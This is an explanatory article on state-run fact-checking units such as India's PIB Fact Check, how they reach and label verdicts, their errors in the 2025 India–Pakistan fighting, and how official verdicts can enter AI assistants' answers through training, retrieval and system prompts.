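# Government fact-checking units in war, and whether AI assistants should defer to them

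## What a government fact-checking unit is

A government fact-checking unit is a state-run or state-directed body that publishes verdicts on whether other people's claims are true. India's unit, PIB Fact Check, belongs to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. On 7 May 2025, India launched air strikes on Pakistan in Operation Sindoor. Social media accounts soon shared a photograph of a wrecked aircraft as proof that Pakistan had shot down an Indian Rafale, a French-built fighter, near the city of Bahawalpur. PIB Fact Check replied on X that the picture was old and showed an Indian Air Force MiG-21 that crashed in Moga district, Punjab, in 2021 (quoted in The Week, 2025).

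Magazines have employed people to check their own articles since the 1920s. The Indian post is a newer kind of fact check. *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) calls this kind external, meaning a published, evidence-based analysis of something already in circulation. The post settled only where a photograph came from, not whether India had lost a Rafale that night.

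Others could check the unit's claim independently. Newschecker, an independent Indian site, used Google's image search to find the photograph in a *Times of India* report of 21 May 2021, which named the dead pilot. Soch Fact Check, an independent Pakistani organisation, traced the photograph to the same crash, although the Rafale story made Pakistan's air force look good.

### The five stages of an independent check

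How much a reader has to take on trust depends on how the checker worked. The usual yardstick comes from the media scholar Lucas Graves, who studied American fact-checkers on the job and described their routines in *Anatomy of a fact check* (2017). A recent review of formal methods for fact-checking, *SoK* (2026), still treats his ethnography as the canonical account. Alam, Bilal and Hossain (2025), in *Arbiters of Truth*, a study of the Indian and Pakistani government units, set out his findings as five stages:

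1. Choose a claim to check.
2. Contact the person or body that made it.
3. Trace where the claim came from.
4. Consult experts and sources.
5. Publish the check, with its evidence, as openly as possible.

Contacting the author of a claim gives them a chance to produce evidence that the checker missed, and publishing the evidence lets readers repeat the check. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies independent fact-checkers, bases its code on making checks repeatable. *SoK* quotes its rule that signatories must give their sources "in enough detail that readers can replicate" the check. Certified checkers can still be wrong, but this rule helps readers find their mistakes. Four of the code's five commitments concern process: fairness, open sources, open method and open corrections.

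An independent fact-checker is an organisation outside state and party control that publishes its evidence and method with each verdict. Like state units, independent fact-checkers regularly use government sources. Graves and Amazeen note that the recognised authorities whose data they use are, in practice, often official or academic. Independent fact-checkers differ from state units in who picks the claims and what the reader gets to see.

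State units tend to fall short at both points. Montaña-Niño, Vziatysheva and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checkers on the Fringe*, compared nine state or partisan organizations in Russia, Brazil, India, China and Singapore that call their work fact-checking, reading the 30 latest posts from each. None had published a check that found a claim to be true. Alam and colleagues looked at 17 posts by the Pakistani government's unit from late 2022 and early 2023 and found that every one concerned the government or politicians tied to it. The unit put the same English text above each screenshot, calling fake news illegal and a disservice to the nation. It never explained its method and usually didn't explain its grounds. Seventeen posts from one turbulent period is a small sample, but the pattern has a structural cause. When a ministry checks a claim about itself, the source it consults is also the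 subject of the claim, and the person it should contact for comment is often its critic.

### The kinds of state body

The simplest kind of government fact-checking unit is an extension of the government press office. Pakistan's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting opened its fact-checking account in 2018 and India's Press Information Bureau set up its unit in 2019, well before the fighting of 2025, and neither began as a war service. Alam and colleagues found that in the last two months of 2022, about 41% of the Indian unit's checks dealt with business, finance or the economy, and only one post in 44 dealt with war or conflict. Much of this work is useful but routine, such as warning people about fake cash handouts.

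Governments created other units in response to an emergency. Ethiopia's government launched a service called Ethiopia State of Emergency Fact Check in November 2020, as its forces went to war with the ruling party of the northern region of Tigray. The service issued verdicts on reports about that war.

Some armed forces publish verdicts without a dedicated fact-checking unit. US Central Command, the headquarters that directs American operations in the Middle East, has posted replies to adversaries that label their statement "claim" and its own "truth". These posts are official fact checks, meaning verdicts that a state body publishes in the form of a fact check, whoever wrote them, but in substance they are military press statements.

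Other bodies track foreign influence campaigns. The European Union's diplomatic service has run EUvsDisinfo since 2015, when member states asked for a response to Russian disinformation, and it keeps a public database of pro-Kremlin claims and rebuttals. France created VIGINUM in 2021 to detect foreign interference online. Its reports concentrate on who operates a network of accounts and how the material spreads, so it is only loosely a fact-checking unit. Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation, also founded in 2021, answers to the country's National Security and Defence Council. Since the full-scale invasion of 2022 it has been rebutting claims by the invading army, which gives it a far more direct stake in the answers than the other two have.

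The Russian Telegram channel War on Fakes and its companion website copy the look of an independent fact-checker while hiding who owns them. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* dates the channel's launch to the day before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Researchers call it pseudo fact-checking when an authoritarian government uses the format to discredit criticism, with no real attempt at verification.

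Montaña-Niño and colleagues compared the openness of nine such bodies. They deducted a point for each of seven tests a body failed, including whether it disclosed its owners and funding and whether the IFCN had flagged it as a problem. War on Fakes lost six points, and India's PIB Fact Check lost one, the best result of the nine. The score rewards a unit for admitting that it belongs to the government but doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers also found that PIB Fact Check gave sources in only about a fifth of its posts.

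Governments generally justify these units by saying that false claims spread quickly and that the state can correct them. This is often fair, since only a ministry can say for certain whether it is handing out money. Scholars of the units see a second motive. Feng (2024), in *Propagandistic Use of Fact-Checking in Health Crisis*, examined 185 Covid-19 posts by a pro-government outlet in Hong Kong and concluded that the outlet had co-opted the fact-checking format to defend the authorities and spread their account. Independent fact-checkers spent two decades earning a reputation for care, and a government that copies their stamps and layout gains some of that reputation. Feng cites Mexico, where a state outlet started a fact-checking project in 2019 under a name that other fact-checkers already used. A single unit can act on both motives, even in the same week's posts.

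### Why war raises the stakes

In peacetime, a reader who doubts a ministry's claim can usually wait a day or two for a newspaper to investigate it. War makes such reporting much harder. When fighting began in Tigray in 2020, phone and internet lines into the region went dead, and Ethiopia's government kept most reporters out for months, so there were few other accounts to compare with the official one. False images also multiply during war. Photos of old crashes get new captions, as in Moga, and fact-checkers covering the US and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 also had to deal with AI-generated images.

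The harder problem is that the state holds facts nobody else has. *In uncertain times, fact-checkers are working with special urgency* (Jacobson, 2026) describes how the American site PolitiFact handled the US bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025. President Trump said the key facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". Military experts told PolitiFact that a damage assessment starts with satellite and drone images and pilots' reports, but these targets lay hundreds of feet underground, where satellites could not photograph them. Without people on the ground, the US would have to listen in on Iranian officials or find informants, and the finished judgement would carry a stated level of confidence. This takes longer than the president had before he spoke. PolitiFact could therefore show that his certainty was premature, but it could not establish what the bombs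 had done. Nine months later, little more was known for sure.

A government at war is also an interested party, because it gains or loses by what people believe about the war. News of military losses damages morale and news of civilian deaths loses it allies, so the body with the best information often has the strongest reason to slant it. Feng notes that in authoritarian states, newsroom fact-checkers tend to wait for the official clarification in a crisis and debunk claims only afterwards. Their verdict then looks independent but repeats the government's.

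Some countries have few independent fact-checking organisations. Alam and colleagues counted 29 active ones in India in December 2025 and three in Pakistan. The Duke Reporters' Lab census listed 437 fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, after a year in which more than 30 stopped and 10 started (Ryan 2026, *2026 census*). About 30% of the organisations that answered an IFCN survey reported pressure or interference from the authorities.

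### Official records and official denials

An "official source" is any statement, record or dataset that a state body issues, and some deserve much more trust than others. Officials create records such as birth registers and court files in the course of ordinary administration, usually before anyone is arguing about the contents, and other people depend on those records being right. An official denial responds to a claim, and the body that issues it would suffer if the public believed that claim.

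In one Pakistani case, posts alleged that a visit to Canada by members of parliament had cost the treasury $1.6 million. The government's unit labelled the claim fake and attached a press release in which the National Assembly rejected the figure. The unit never gave the real cost, though the Assembly presumably had the receipts, so readers had no record to check the denial against. The Moga verdict, by contrast, pointed to a crash that newspapers had covered four years earlier, before anyone had a reason to lie about a Rafale.

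A government's own records can also be evidence against its claims. On the first day of the 2026 war, PolitiFact examined Trump's statement that Iran could "soon" have missiles able to reach the United States, and found that a 2025 federal assessment had put that capability years away. Asking whether to trust "the government" would not have helped, because two parts of the government disagreed.

The distinction has limits. Officials can doctor a register or stop publishing it, and in war they have reasons to do both. Denials are often true, but a reader can't tell a true one from a false one until some record or outside evidence appears.

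### How an AI assistant comes to face the same question

Many people now put questions like these to AI assistants such as ChatGPT. An assistant is built on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Three things largely determine what the assistant writes about a disputed event.

Developers first train the model on a very large collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further towards answers that people or other models rate as good. The model does not keep a record of its sources, so it often cannot identify where a particular belief came from. Wording that recurs across many pages tends to influence it more, so a ministry's statement can gain influence when a hundred news sites copy it, even though every copy has the same origin. Training also stops at some date, so a model that finished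 training in April 2025 would contain nothing about the strikes of that May.

In retrieval, software searches the web or a database, picks some documents and gives their text to the model along with the user's question, and the model writes its answer from them. In the first hours of a war, an official fact check may be one of very few documents that address the exact claim a user asks about, so the software has a good chance of picking it.

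The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. The developer or the operator (the company that built a product on the model) writes it and can use it to instruct the model to prefer certain sources, including official ones. Users normally don't see it.

An official verdict can enter an answer by any of these routes, and the person asking may not notice. The Rafale post on X carried the Indian government's name, but an assistant answers in an even tone, perhaps with links, and a ministry's denial can sound the same as a newspaper's findings. The assistant has in effect decided whose word to rely on. It defers when it accepts a verdict because of who issued it, without weighing the evidence. Deferring to PIB Fact Check about the Moga photograph would have produced the right answer. Deferring to it on whether Pakistan had shot down a Rafale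 that same night would have been riskier, because the Indian government was an interested party and no newspaper from 2021 could settle the question.

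## How a unit reaches a verdict and who controls it

In July 2025 a WhatsApp message advertised "Blood on Call", a national helpline on the number 104 for people who needed blood. PIB Fact Check called the claim misleading and said the government ran no such scheme. *Fact Check Government*, a running list of stories about such verdicts by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, includes the case. PIB has published most of the procedure it uses to label messages like this.

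### From query to label

Anyone who doubts a message can send it to the unit by WhatsApp, email or a web portal, and gets an automated reply. According to PIB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the staff also look for claims on their own initiative and take requests from ministries, so a ministry that dislikes a news report can ask for a check. The unit counts every message as a "query", treats queries about the central government as "actionable" and sets the rest aside. "Blood on Call" qualified because it was presented as a government scheme.

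The staff then compare the claim with government websites, press releases and official social media accounts, and ask the ministry concerned. In 2023 they asked through a PIB officer attached to that ministry, according to an earlier version of the same PIB document. For pictures and videos they use tools such as reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of an image. They do not consult independent fact-checkers. When a claim concerns the government's own business, they also exclude news reports and private research, because the unit "relies only on official sources of information".

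PIB then applies one of three labels. "Fake" covers any factually incorrect content about the government that could deceive people, whether or not anyone meant harm. "Misleading" covers information that is partly true, selective or distorted and that someone presented with the intention of deceiving. "True" covers whatever proves correct. "Misleading" sounds milder than "fake", but it accuses someone of intending to deceive, and the published procedure doesn't require staff to contact that person. PIB has no label for "unproven", which is often the only honest verdict in the first days of a war.

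The unit publishes its checks as posts on X, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Telegram and a WhatsApp channel. Those accounts are also its archive, so deleting a post removes the public record of the verdict. PIB gives an email address for enquiries but describes no procedure for corrections or appeals. The IFCN requires its signatories to publish a corrections policy and to try to make sure that people who saw the original also see the correction.

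### What official evidence can settle

Suppose a newspaper reports that a ministry has quietly issued an unpopular order. If the ministry did no such thing, the unit finds nothing on the ministry's website, the ministry denies the report, and the verdict is "fake". The same happens if the ministry did issue the order and now wants to disown it, so a reader can learn from the verdict only that the ministry denies the story. A unit that works this way can find a critic wrong, but it can find the government wrong only if a ministry admits the mistake or one official document contradicts another.

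How much this matters depends on the claim, as three verdicts from 2026 show. In November the unit called a post about the number of religious holidays in Delhi's central government offices in 2027 misleading, according to the news agency IANS's *PIB fact check clarifies ‘misleading’ number of religious holiday claim* (2026). The government decides that list, and anyone who has it can count the holidays. In July the unit denied a media report that the IT ministry had told other ministries not to use cybersecurity models from OpenAI and Anthropic. No document can show that an advisory does not exist, so readers had to take the ministry's word. ANI's *PIB Debunks Fake MeitY Advisory on OpenAI, Anthropic Use* (2026) adds that the unit urged the public to rely only on official sources. In October the unit labelled as misleading posts claiming that home ministry officials had approached the opposition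 leader Rahul Gandhi and his sister, the MP Priyanka Gandhi, to end a standoff outside the Election Commission's headquarters, according to IANS's *PIB debunks claims on MHA reaching out to Rahul, Priyanka* (2026). Governments don't usually keep a public register of such approaches, so the unit gave the same label to this claim as to the holiday post, though readers could check only the holiday post.

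On 30 June 2022, Tapasya, of the investigative group The Reporters' Collective, reported that India's central government had moved to make Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number, compulsory for children under six who receive food at state childcare centres. Only 23% of children under five had an Aadhaar number. The women and child development ministry tweeted a denial, and PIB Fact Check labelled the story fake the same day without attaching a document. Tapasya then filed questions about the label under the Right to Information (RTI) Act, India's freedom of information law, and described the answers in The Wire's *RTI Exposes Government’s Fraudulent Fact-Check Mechanism*. PIB replied that it had based the check on the ministry's tweet, and enclosed a picture of the tweet. The ministry cited guidelines dated 1 August 2022, a month after the label.

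Tapasya concludes that the ministry changed its policy after her story and then used the new policy to call the story false. This is her inference, and she has a stake in it. But the tweet and the August date come from the government's own replies, and they show that in at least this case the check added nothing to the denial. In Deccan Herald's *PIB Fact Check got over 28k actionable queries since November 2020*, India's information minister at the time called the process "rigorous" and listed multiple layers of cross-checking, all of them inside the government.

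### The figures and the quarrel over them

The most quoted numbers about the unit come from a request under the same law. In April 2023 two lawyers from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, published PIB's answers to their request in The Wire's *Out of Nearly 1.2 Lakh Queries in 3 Years, PIB’s Fact-Check Unit* (1.2 lakh is 120,000). Since April 2020 the unit had received 118,948 queries, and about 1% of them had led to a fact check (1,223). It counted 1,189 of those fact checks, about 97%, as fake news it had "busted".

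PIB Fact Check responded by labelling the article "misleading". In objections that The Wire printed with replies, PIB gave a newer total of 119,572 queries, of which 80,236 had nothing to do with the central government. It said it had answered all of the remaining 39,336, which were actionable, mostly by writing back to the person who asked. It had posted 1,225 checks publicly, and one post could deal with many queries.

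PIB's objection had some merit, because the article called the 1% an "action rate" when, on PIB's figures, it measures how often a query led to a public post, not how often anyone got an answer. The lawyers replied that they had used PIB's signed statement, which gave 1,223 as the number of "total Fact Checks done", and that they had mentioned duplicate queries and a ministerial figure of 37,000 actionable ones. PIB was judging an article about itself, partly on a breakdown that it had not included in its reply to the lawyers' request.

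The 97% is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because people send in messages they already suspect, and a checker that works from tip-offs will mostly find falsehoods. The other 34 checks ended differently, so the unit could reach another verdict. In Parliament, though, the ministry apparently counted every published check as a case of fake news. In March 2025 it said that the unit had identified 1,575 cases of "fake news" since 2022, including 97 in 2025, as reported in Newslaundry's *PIB unit identified over 1,500 cases of ‘fake news’ about Modi govt* (2025). That leaves 1,478 cases for 2022 to 2024, which matches the total number of checks in PIB's *Yearly Fact Checks* (338 in 2022, 557 in 2023 and 583 in 2024).

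The unit has since grown busier. By 28 February 2026 it had received 257,825 queries, 73,565 of them actionable, and had published 2,875 checks, or about one for every 26 actionable queries. It published 611 of those checks in 2025, the year of the fighting with Pakistan.

PIB also told the lawyers that a joint director and an assistant director ran the unit, and that no subject experts assessed their work. A parliamentary committee had counted further units in 17 regional offices, which may have shared the work. Even so, 39,336 actionable queries in about three years is roughly 35 a day, which leaves little time for more than a search of official websites and a message to the ministry.

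### What readers get to see

The closest study of what government units post is by Alam and colleagues, who collected 312 English-language items from six South Asian fact-checkers. Two were government units, India's PIB Fact Check and the Pakistani information ministry's account. The others were BOOM in India, Soch Fact Check in Pakistan, and the fact-checking services that the French news agency AFP runs in each country. Most of the items date from November and December 2022. The Pakistani ministry had posted only six checks in those two months, so the researchers extended its period to September 2022 through February 2023, which brought the total to 17.

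Two of them each sorted the same trial set of 30 claims into ten topics. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.66, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They call this below the usual standard but acceptable.

In Pakistan, every government check was political, compared with about 35% of items at Soch Fact Check and about 45% at AFP's service. In India, by contrast, politics made up a smaller share of posts at the government's PIB Fact Check (27%) than at BOOM (35%) or AFP (43%).

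The researchers disagreed with this reading. After reading the 61 government posts closely, they decided that the Indian unit's many business and finance checks were political too, since they involved the prime minister or other state institutions. The modest kappa matters here because the method allowed only one topic per claim, and a false promise of cash in the prime minister's name is both a political rumour and a likely scam. The result for Pakistan is more reliable because the counts and the close reading agree.

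Their finding about evidence is better supported. The Indian unit, like the Pakistani one, did not explain its methods or give the correct figure when it rejected a wrong one. For example, it denied that a visit by Prime Minister Modi had cost 300 million rupees (about $3.6 million) but did not publish the real cost. For some hoaxes in the sample, such as a report that Modi had resigned, a simple denial was enough.

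The authors warn against generalising from a small dataset and a single period. They read only the government posts closely, so we can't tell from the study how the independent checkers would have scored on the same test. For the independents they worked from headlines, and a website's evidence is usually in the article itself. The finding also doesn't hold for all of PIB's output, since Montaña-Niño and colleagues found sources in some of its posts.

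### When the label was wrong

On 16 December 2020 PIB Fact Check labelled as fake an advertisement for 2,000 jobs at the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic security agency. It said the agency recruited through national examinations. The advertisement was real and was due to appear three days later in *Employment News*, a weekly that belongs to the same ministry as PIB. The weekly announced that the Intelligence Bureau had confirmed the notice in writing, and PIB Fact Check deleted its tweet, according to The Week's *Govt handle 'fact-checks' PIB Fact Check on Intelligence Bureau recruitment*. ThePrint's *PIB Fact Check Unit calls IB job notice ‘fake’, then deletes tweet* quotes government sources who said the Intelligence Bureau had raised the error itself, and that the notice might have missed some of the usual checks.

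This was a routine claim about government recruitment, the kind the unit should be best at checking. The correction came within about a day because the wronged party was a state agency with a document and direct access to the ministry, neither of which a newspaper or a private citizen has.

The dispute with Reuters in January 2026 did not end as quickly. Reuters had reported that India proposed to make smartphone makers share their source code, the underlying programming of a phone, as part of a package of 83 security standards. It had examined IT ministry documents about meetings with Apple, Samsung, Google and Xiaomi. PIB Fact Check called the report fake. In a post that appears in The Wire's *Union govt refutes report that it asked smartphone makers* (2026), it said that the government had not proposed "any measure to force" manufacturers to share source code, but acknowledged that the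 ministry was consulting the industry on mobile security and had framed no final rules. NDTV noted that Reuters stood by its story.

Part of the Reuters story may have been out of date. The industry body MAIT said that officials had removed the wording on source code from the 2023 standards the previous June, and a newspaper explainer that LexisNexis (2026) republished said Reuters seemed unaware of this. According to Lokmat Times' *Govt refutes report on forcing smartphone makers to share source code* (2026), the IT ministry also complained that the coverage quoted no statement from the manufacturers or their associations. But "fake" suggests that a reporter made the story up, and Reuters had documents. If MAIT was right, a fair verdict would have been that the government had discussed such a rule with phone makers and dropped the most alarming part.

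The Wire has compiled five verdicts that it considers wrong. It is an interested party, since three of them targeted its own reporting, but two of the cases are still instructive. In June 2020 PIB Fact Check said that people were misinterpreting the defence minister's remarks as an admission that Chinese soldiers had crossed to the Indian side of the disputed border. Two months later the defence ministry acknowledged a transgression in a document, which it then took down. In the other case, The Wire reported that the family of a border guard killed in the violence in the state of Manipur had not received the compensation that the home minister had promised. The unit called this fake because the family had received 1.6 million rupees, but that money came from the force's group insurance scheme, which its members pay into, and was not the promised compensation.

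Ayush Tiwari's Newslaundry article *The embarrassment that is PIB Fact Check* distinguishes repudiating a claim, which means denying it, from refuting it, which means showing that it is false. When the magazine Caravan reported in 2020 that the government's Covid-19 task force had not met in the week before the prime minister extended the lockdown, the national medical research council denied it and PIB Fact Check labelled the report baseless. The reporter asked for the minutes of the meetings, which would have refuted the report, but got no answer.

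### What a state unit does well

Nobody has checked a random sample of the unit's verdicts, so its error rate is unknown. These cases made the news, but most of the unit's work is too routine to do so. Dhasmana (2025) reported in *Answering queries on welfare schemes is bulk of govt fact-check unit's work* that people mainly ask about welfare schemes, government jobs and recruitment examinations. The unit also publishes warnings about deepfakes, forged letters and bogus government websites, according to IANS's *PIB Fact Check Unit publishes 2,913 fact checks dispelling fake narratives*. Even Tiwari grants that its checks of WhatsApp rumours are useful, because habitual forwarders will listen to a government body.

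For claims like these, a state unit has advantages over a newsroom. It can ask the office that would have issued the letter, while an independent fact-checker asking the same office might wait days for a reply. The unit can also be fast. It published its verdict on the holiday list the day the claim appeared. When a false notice invites job seekers to pay a registration fee, a correct answer the same evening is more useful than a well-documented one the next week. During the fighting of May 2025, the unit could tell travellers at once that India had not barred them from its airports.

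But the unit uses the same procedure and labels for a helpline hoax as for a claim that the government broke a promise or lost territory to a foreign army.

### Who controls the units

Career officers of the Indian Information Service, the government's communications corps, run PIB Fact Check. PIB says the unit's purpose is to deter people who create and spread fake news. A senior officer of the service heads the unit and reports to PIB's principal director general, who is also the government's principal spokesperson. The official who speaks for the government therefore also oversees the verdicts on what others say about it, and a person with a complaint can write only to the same office. In 2023 the unit had no budget of its own and no basis in statute, and a rule that would have given such a unit's verdicts legal force was challenged in court.

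The IFCN would reject the unit however accurate it was. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* bars organisations whose editorial work is controlled by a state, a party or a politician. It admits organisations that take state money, provided an assessor finds a clear separation between the funder and the editors. According to the IFCN, the ban on state-controlled media took effect in April 2020, as part of a revision that fact-checkers worldwide had ratified the previous December. Two other requirements reflect the same reasoning. Signatories must check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source where more than one exists, and must tell readers about any interest that could affect a source's evidence. A signatory can therefore quote a ministry's denial, but must point out that the ministry is a party to the dispute. The code also tells readers that they can complain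 directly to the network about a signatory's mistakes.

France limited its body by restricting what it may examine. VIGINUM is hardly independent, since it works under the secretariat that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister. But its founding decree limits its remit with four criteria, the first of which is foreign origin, according to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The decree, as quoted at another hearing there, covers operations that involve a foreign state or other foreign body and that aim to spread plainly false or misleading claims online, deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The claims must also be capable of harming the nation's fundamental interests. A French newspaper that gets a story about a French ministry wrong meets almost none of these conditions, so the government can't use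 VIGINUM to answer it.

VIGINUM also has an ethics and scientific committee, whose members come from the courts, science and the media. According to the government information site Vie publique, the committee receives all of VIGINUM's analysis notes and publishes an annual report. Vie publique adds that the government consulted parliamentary leaders of all parties when it created VIGINUM, and took account of comments on the committee's role from the data protection authority and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. The committee is attached to the same secretariat as VIGINUM, and its listed powers are to advise, read and report, but not to withdraw a finding. Still, people outside the chain of command read all of VIGINUM's notes, and PIB has no equivalent.

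Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation, under the country's security council, has a much looser remit. In mid-July 2022 it published a list of people under the heading "Speakers who promote narratives consonant with Russian propaganda". Morgan (2022), in *Ukraine declares Rand Paul, Tulsi Gabbard, other Americans are Russian propagandists*, counted dozens of names, among them Senator Paul, the former congresswoman Gabbard and the journalist Glenn Greenwald. The test in that heading is agreement with Russian propaganda, and an argument against sending weapons to Ukraine could meet it without containing a false statement. A country under invasion has an understandable interest in knowing who repeats the invader's arguments, but a list of such people is not a fact check and does not show that anyone on it said something false.

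The EU's diplomatic service made a similar mistake in peacetime, but the outlets it labelled could go to court. Its EUvsDisinfo database listed articles from three Dutch outlets as disinformation: the regional newspaper *De Gelderlander*, the combative blog GeenStijl and the news site The Post Online. Poynter (2018) reported that all three articles were critical of Ukraine. Jurjens and van den Brink (2018), who were lawyers for the outlets, write in *The problems with EU measures against fake news* that the database faulted one article for giving no supporting facts although it was full of links to sources, and that another article only reported a political discussion in which some speakers had criticised Ukraine. They say that the EU at first removed two of the entries but refused to publish a correction and defended the third, and that it conceded every point only a few days before a court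 hearing in Amsterdam.

On 8 March 2018 the EU team behind the database announced on its front page that all three articles had been "wrongly included", and said it was improving its internal procedures. *EUvsDisinfo Publicly Retracts Disinformation Labels After Lawsuit Threats And Political Pressure* (Schenk, 2018) reproduces the full statement. That same week the Dutch parliament had passed a motion declaring that government bodies should not label publications as fake news, according to Lead Stories' *Dutch Parliament Approves Motion Calling To Disband EUvsDisinfo* (2018). DutchNews (2018) reported that the interior minister at first supported the project but then agreed to lobby for its abolition. The lobbying failed, and the database is still running.

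According to European Interest, the *Financial Times* attributed the errors partly to the project's reliance on outside groups with their own agendas. *Is the EU Disinformation Review Compliant with EU Law?*, a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the project's regular bulletin, focused on procedure. The diplomatic service had conceded that its method was "ad hoc". It did not notify outlets before or after labelling them, and its page for reporting mistakes existed only in English. The complainants wanted the service to publish its method and give journalists a way to respond, or else end the bulletin. EUvsDisinfo now tells visitors that its entries are not an official EU position, and that a listed outlet does not necessarily have links to the Kremlin or intend to deceive.

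## India and Pakistan in 2025: false images and real losses

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Two weeks later, early on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps. More than 70 people died in the four days of fighting before the ceasefire of 10 May, according to Prothom Alo's *India defence chief says jet downed in Pakistan conflict*.

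PIB Fact Check posted throughout the conflict, and most of its verdicts were about where a picture, video or letter had come from. This is the kind of wartime work that state units do most reliably, partly because outsiders can often repeat the checks.

### What an image search can settle

A reverse image search works on still frames from a video as well as on photographs. If it finds the same picture on a page older than the alleged event, the picture can't show that event, whoever ran the search. Finding no earlier copy doesn't prove that the picture is genuine, because it may be a fake or an older picture that nobody had put online before.

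Newslaundry's *Zubair vs the fake news machine* gives the times of the unit's first seven verdicts, from the evening of 6 May to the following afternoon. The Indian news site Onmanorama listed verdicts up to 9 May. Some of these verdicts follow, with what a reader could have checked each one against.

| What posts claimed | The unit's verdict | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a Rafale wreck near Bahawalpur | MiG-21 that crashed in Moga in 2021 | Newspaper reports from May 2021 with the same photograph |
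| Another photograph of a downed Rafale | MiG-29 that crashed in Rajasthan in September 2024 | News reports from September 2024 with the same photograph |
| Clip of a burning Rafale | Mirage 2000 that crashed near Gwalior in February 2025 | A state television broadcast of 6 February 2025 |
| Video of an attack on Hazira port in Gujarat | Oil tanker explosion of July 2021 | Earlier copies of the video |
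| Video of a drone strike in Jalandhar | Farm fire | The time on the video, 7.39 pm, which was before the reported strike |
| Defence-research letter admitting faults in BrahMos missile parts | Forged, because no such scientist worked there | Nothing public |
| Pakistan destroyed an Indian brigade headquarters | Fake | Nothing |

Independent fact-checkers reached the same conclusions about the three aircraft. Newschecker had matched the MiG-21 photograph to the 2021 press reports. *Fact check* (2025), from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, traced the MiG-29 photograph to Indian news coverage of the 2024 crash. The Indian site Alt News searched for frames from the Mirage clip and found that the state channel DD News had aired it in February.

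Deutsche Welle found that another picture, said to show a Rafale near Bahawalpur, showed a Pakistani Mirage 5 that had crashed on a training flight about three weeks earlier. EBU Spotlight's *Gaza strikes and video game clips falsely shared as 'Operation Sindoor'* traced a video of a burning Pakistani jet, shared as proof of an Indian victory, to a training crash on 15 April. The dates and the area match, so supporters of both countries had probably claimed the same wreck as an enemy loss.

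The last two rows of the table are weaker. Only the government knows who works at its defence laboratories, so readers had to take its word about the missing scientist, though the verdict is plausible. A forged army letter that the unit exposed on 9 May was easier to check, because it named a "Gen V K Narayan" as chief of the army staff and anyone could look up who held that post.

The unit offered no evidence for its denial about the brigade headquarters, and told people to rely on official sources. Onmanorama reports two similar denials from 9 May, of a suicide attack on an army brigade in Rajouri and of a claim that India's military had bombed its own city of Amritsar. Three of the 16 verdicts on the two outlets' lists simply denied an event. All three denials may be true, but the unit gave them the same stamp as its image checks.

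### From an old picture to "no Rafale lost"

The unit's posts about the aircraft pictures identified only the crash each one showed, but within hours others were treating the posts as verdicts on the battle. On 7 May the news agency PTI reported that a viral post had "falsely claimed" the downing of a Rafale near Bahawalpur, and gave the photograph's age as its reason. The same report, published in The Week as *Pro-Pakistan handles sharing old photos of air crashes*, quoted unnamed Indian officials who accused Pakistan of "fabricating stories of miraculous military victories". That evening a Firstpost headline, *‘Fake news, old images’* (2025), reported that PIB had fact-checked "claims that Pakistan downed India's Rafale aircraft". The fact-checking site Digiteye India, in *Fake video being shared as India's Rafale jet shot down by Pakistan*, cited the unit's post about the photograph as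 an official denial that Pakistan had shot down a Rafale.

Indian diplomats also used the verdict. After the Chinese state tabloid *Global Times* reported the Pakistani air force's claims, India's embassy in Beijing told it to check its facts before "pushing out this kind of disinformation". Deccan Herald's *Operation Sindoor* says the embassy pointed to the unit's post about the Moga crash, which did not address the air force's claims.

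The unit then made the same mistake itself. In a post that Asianet Newsable reproduces, it said that *China Daily* "falsely claims that at least three Indian jets crashed in Kashmir", because the accompanying image dated from 2019. It was fair to criticize the newspaper for using an old image, but that was no reason to call the report of crashes false.

Independent outlets made similar errors. Newslaundry, which has often criticised the unit, listed "claims that Rafale jets were downed" among the day's misinformation. Deutsche Welle rated as false a post saying that Pakistan had shot down a Rafale and a Su-30, because two of the post's pictures were old.

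Discrediting a picture of a wreck removes one piece of evidence for a loss, but it doesn't show that no aircraft was lost. In the first hours of a battle, an old photograph is much easier to find than a real crash site, so Pakistan's supporters might have shared pictures of old wrecks even if there were new ones. Real photographs did follow. By the end of the month, images of wreckage on social media indicated that India had lost at least one Rafale and one Mirage 2000, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

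Indian newsrooms were also cautious about reporting losses without official confirmation. On 7 May *The Hindu* deleted a post reporting that three Indian jets had crashed in Jammu and Kashmir, because the newspaper had no "on-record official information", according to CPJ's *The Wire's website, 8,000 X accounts blocked in India* (2025).

### What India lost

South First's *‘Were able to understand tactical mistake we made’* (2025) reports that Indian officials avoided the question of losses or said nothing for more than three weeks. On 31 May General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff and India's most senior officer, gave interviews at a security conference in Singapore. He told Bloomberg TV that what mattered was "not the jet being down, but why they were being down". The Star's *India confirms it lost fighter jets in recent Pakistan conflict* (2025) reports that he would not say how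 many jets India had lost and called Pakistan's figure of six "absolutely incorrect". The Wire's *Three things the CDS interviews in Singapore tell us* adds that he placed the losses on the first night, the night the old photographs were supposed to show, and blamed tactical errors.

His rejection of "six" does not rule out the Pakistani military's first claim of five jets: three Rafales, a MiG-29 and a Su-30. The later count of six included a large drone, according to The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor*, so six jets would be the wrong number even if every Pakistani claim were true.

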